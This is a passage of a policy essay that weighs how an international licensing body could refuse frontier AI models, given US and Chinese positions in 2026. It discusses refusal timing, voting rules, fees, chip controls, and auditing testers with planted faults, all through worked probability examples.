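The administration also says it is not imposing licensing at home. Its June order creates no mandatory licence for new models, Just Security notes. In September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

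Yet the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic's models ten days after the June order. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), see this as licensing in practice.

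Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the system is arbitrary and acts only after a model has been released, and suggests that a feud with Anthropic may have mattered more than fear of its models. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Washington has been willing to control American models itself, so its objection seems to be to foreign control of them.

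China's government is friendlier to international rules. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). In October the country's top diplomat, Wang Yi, called for talks with the United States on rules and standards that could apply globally (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). China has also invited more countries to join its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (People's Daily, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*, 2026).

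At the same briefing as that invitation, Guo defended every country's digital sovereignty and its right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, according to the Serbian report *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta* (Kurir, 2026). A government could cite that right against any body that refused one of its training runs. None of these Chinese statements includes an offer to let outsiders block a Chinese model.

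The two governments do cooperate on narrower matters. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. These arrangements give neither government a say over the other's models, but shared tests could later become the basis for a licence.

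A government might accept refusals of its own models if its rival did the same. Suppose releasing a model is worth 2 billion dollars to its home country but does 1 billion of harm there and 10 billion in the rival country. The home government would allow the release. If each country releases one such model, each gains 1 billion from its own and loses 10 billion from the other's. Each would be 9 billion better off if they agreed to refuse both.

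Each country would gain even more by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so both would need a way to detect violations quickly. If most of a model's harm would fall within a government's own country, a careful government would block the model anyway, and an international body would add little.

Judging by their current statements, neither the American nor the Chinese government would let an international body overrule it. The body could still refuse applications from developers in other countries, and from American and Chinese developers if their own government agreed. It would be much weaker than a drug regulator.

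### Refusing before training or before release

A developer loses more if it is refused after training a model than before. Suppose training costs 500 million dollars and the finished model would be worth 2 billion. Refusal before training would cost the developer its expected profit of 1.5 billion, while refusal before release would cost it the full 2 billion because it has already spent the training money. It would therefore fight the later refusal harder, and by then customers and investors may be waiting for the model.

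The body would also know more by then. Take 100 invented projects, 5 of which would produce a dangerous model:

| | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects refused | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Safe projects refused | 10 of 95 | 2 of 95 |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 83 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Dangerous models in existence when the body decides | 0 | 5 |

The early review lets three dangerous projects go ahead. The later one misses only one dangerous model, but thieves might copy some of the four it refuses. The later review leaves fewer dangerous models in circulation if thieves copy fewer than half of those four. This comparison ignores any harm a model does inside the company before release, a risk that would favor early refusal if it is large.

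The body could split its review into stages. Before training, it could judge things that don't depend on predicting the model's behaviour, such as the security of the data centre and whether the developer kept its earlier promises. It could then test the model at set points during training. If it stopped the project after a fifth of the computation, the developer would lose about 100 million dollars in training costs instead of 500 million. It would make a final decision before release. But each extra stage would need more staff and give the developer another chance to lobby.

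Waiting until after release is worst for users. The June suspension took models away from both foreign and American customers who had already started using them.

### What each design choice would cost

Approval bodies that do refuse applications have several features an AI licensing body could copy. Each feature has a drawback and requires the consent of states that might prefer not to be constrained.

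| Design choice | Main cost | Who would have to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| No licence without a positive vote | Some safe models wait or fail | The United States and China, for their own developers |
| Published test thresholds | Developers train their models to pass the test | The United States above all, because its cyber benchmark is classified |
| Members who serve as individuals | Governments can't direct the votes | The United States and China, which would nominate many of the experts |
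| Pooled fees paid on filing | Small developers may be unable to pay | Every state that has to make its developers pay |
| Partial approvals | The body favours some customers over others | States whose users don't get access |
| Control of chips and data centres | Intrusive inspections and possible trade retaliation | The United States, China and chip suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands |

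The voting rule can matter a lot even when members judge applications honestly. Suppose a board has twelve members who vote independently, each with an 80 per cent chance of supporting a safe model and a 30 per cent chance of supporting a dangerous one. If a licence needs eight votes in favour, about 1 per cent of dangerous models pass and 7 per cent of safe ones fail. If the licence is automatic unless eight members oppose it, almost every safe model passes, but so do 28 per cent of dangerous ones.

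The positive-vote rule would block some safe models, which is a real loss. The board could reduce it by letting developers reapply quickly with new evidence. A state might still suspect that rivals were deliberately holding its companies back, which is an argument for requiring members to explain their votes in writing.

Published thresholds would make such suspicions easier to check. The body could publish what it measures and the score a model needs, but keep the test questions secret. It would also have to revise the thresholds as models improve, and announce each change early enough that no developer could claim to be its target.

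Individual members would be more independent if, as at the Radio Regulations Board, they couldn't intervene in decisions about their own country. American and Chinese members, for example, couldn't vote on models from their own countries. Both governments would probably resist this rule more than any other part of the membership rules. They might accept it more readily if their nationals could still question the evidence.

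Filing fees would still leave a licensing body dependent on developers if only a few of them paid. Two hundred staff at 500,000 dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year. If five developers each filed one application, each would pay 20 million, or 1 per cent of a 2 billion dollar licence. If one developer left, the body would lose a fifth of its income. A reserve covering two years of costs would protect it from that loss, and lower fees for applications involving less computation would help small developers.

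Partial approval is the easiest option to defend politically because the developer gets something. Its problems appeared when Mythos 5 became available again to about 100 organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers. Those customers were also all American. An international body would have to decide whether a hospital in Kenya or a power company in Brazil could have the same access, and would need a way to stop approved users from passing it on.

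Controlling access to computing power would be the most effective way to stop a developer from continuing after being refused a licence. The United States already uses such controls against China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

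NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures. China had an obvious way to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month. An international body that cut off a large state's chips could face the same response.

The control may weaken over time. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was still allowed to buy while it built its own industry, though he thought that industry was many years behind. An international version would also have to send inspectors into American data centres, which Trump seems to have ruled out for now in his Shenzhen speech.

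Controlling chips wouldn't prevent every kind of exit either. The American framework doesn't restrict open models (whose weights anyone can download) after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It also relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which gives it little influence over Chinese developers. If the body refused a closed model, customers could switch to an open one with similar abilities. The body would have to decide on open models before their release, because it couldn't recall every copy later.

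Requiring a positive vote for approval and guaranteeing access to models would probably do most to make refusals possible. The body couldn't find faults without access, and it might not be able to act on them if approval didn't require a vote. Both measures would require a concession that neither the United States nor China has offered. Shared tests and published thresholds could come first, because governments could adopt them without giving up the final decision.

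### Judging a body that refuses almost nothing

Suppose the body gets 5 applications a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of deserving refusal. Even if it judged every application correctly, it would have about a 28 per cent chance (0.95²⁵) of refusing none of the 25 it received over five years.

| Type of body | Chance of no refusals in five years |
|---|---|
| Refuses every model that deserves it | 28 per cent |
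| Refuses half of them | 53 per cent |
| Never refuses | 100 per cent |

A record without refusals is only slight evidence that a body is weak. Someone who initially thought a perfect body and one that never refuses were equally likely should, after seeing such a record, raise the probability that the body never refuses from 50 to 78 per cent. It would take about 12 years to receive 59 applications, the number needed to bring a perfect body's chance of such a record below 5 per cent.

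Negotiation would make the record even less informative. If developers repaired or withdrew four out of every five models that deserved refusal, a perfect body would need to refuse only 1 per cent of applications. It would then have about a 78 per cent chance of refusing nothing in five years.

A body could therefore do a lot of good while refusing almost nothing. Suppose five of the 25 applications are for models with serious faults. The developers fix four of the models after they fail the body's tests and withdraw the fifth. The body has kept five dangerous versions off the market without formally refusing any. Another body might approve all five unchanged and report the same refusal rate.

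An outside auditor could tell the two bodies apart much sooner by giving the testers altered copies of older models, some with a hidden fault and some without. If the testers caught all 20 faults, we could be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 86 per cent of similar faults. The auditor would have to mix the copies into routine testing, because 20 extra applications would stand out among five real ones. The method can't measure how well testers find faults that nobody has thought of.

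The body would need to publish records that outsiders could check:

- every application, including those that developers withdrew or that are still pending, with dates
- each model's results on the same tests at filing and at approval
- the changes and conditions the body required, and whether the developer kept to them
- the staff's recommendation, the votes and the reasons for the decision
- the body's provisional opinion when a developer withdrew
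- the amount of access and computing power the testers had
- the results of tests with planted faults, including false alarms
- serious incidents after approval, and whether the tests had looked for the cause

The comparison of each model at filing and at approval would be the most useful item. If models regularly had a dangerous fault at filing that was gone by approval, the body would have good evidence of its effect. Developers might submit poor early versions to make improvement easy to show, so the body should also compare each model with the developer's previous model.

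Some of these records would help attackers if the body published them at once. The body could withhold the details of a fault until developers had repaired every affected model, while letting auditors from several countries see the full file. It could still publish the number of failed tests, withdrawals and repairs every year.
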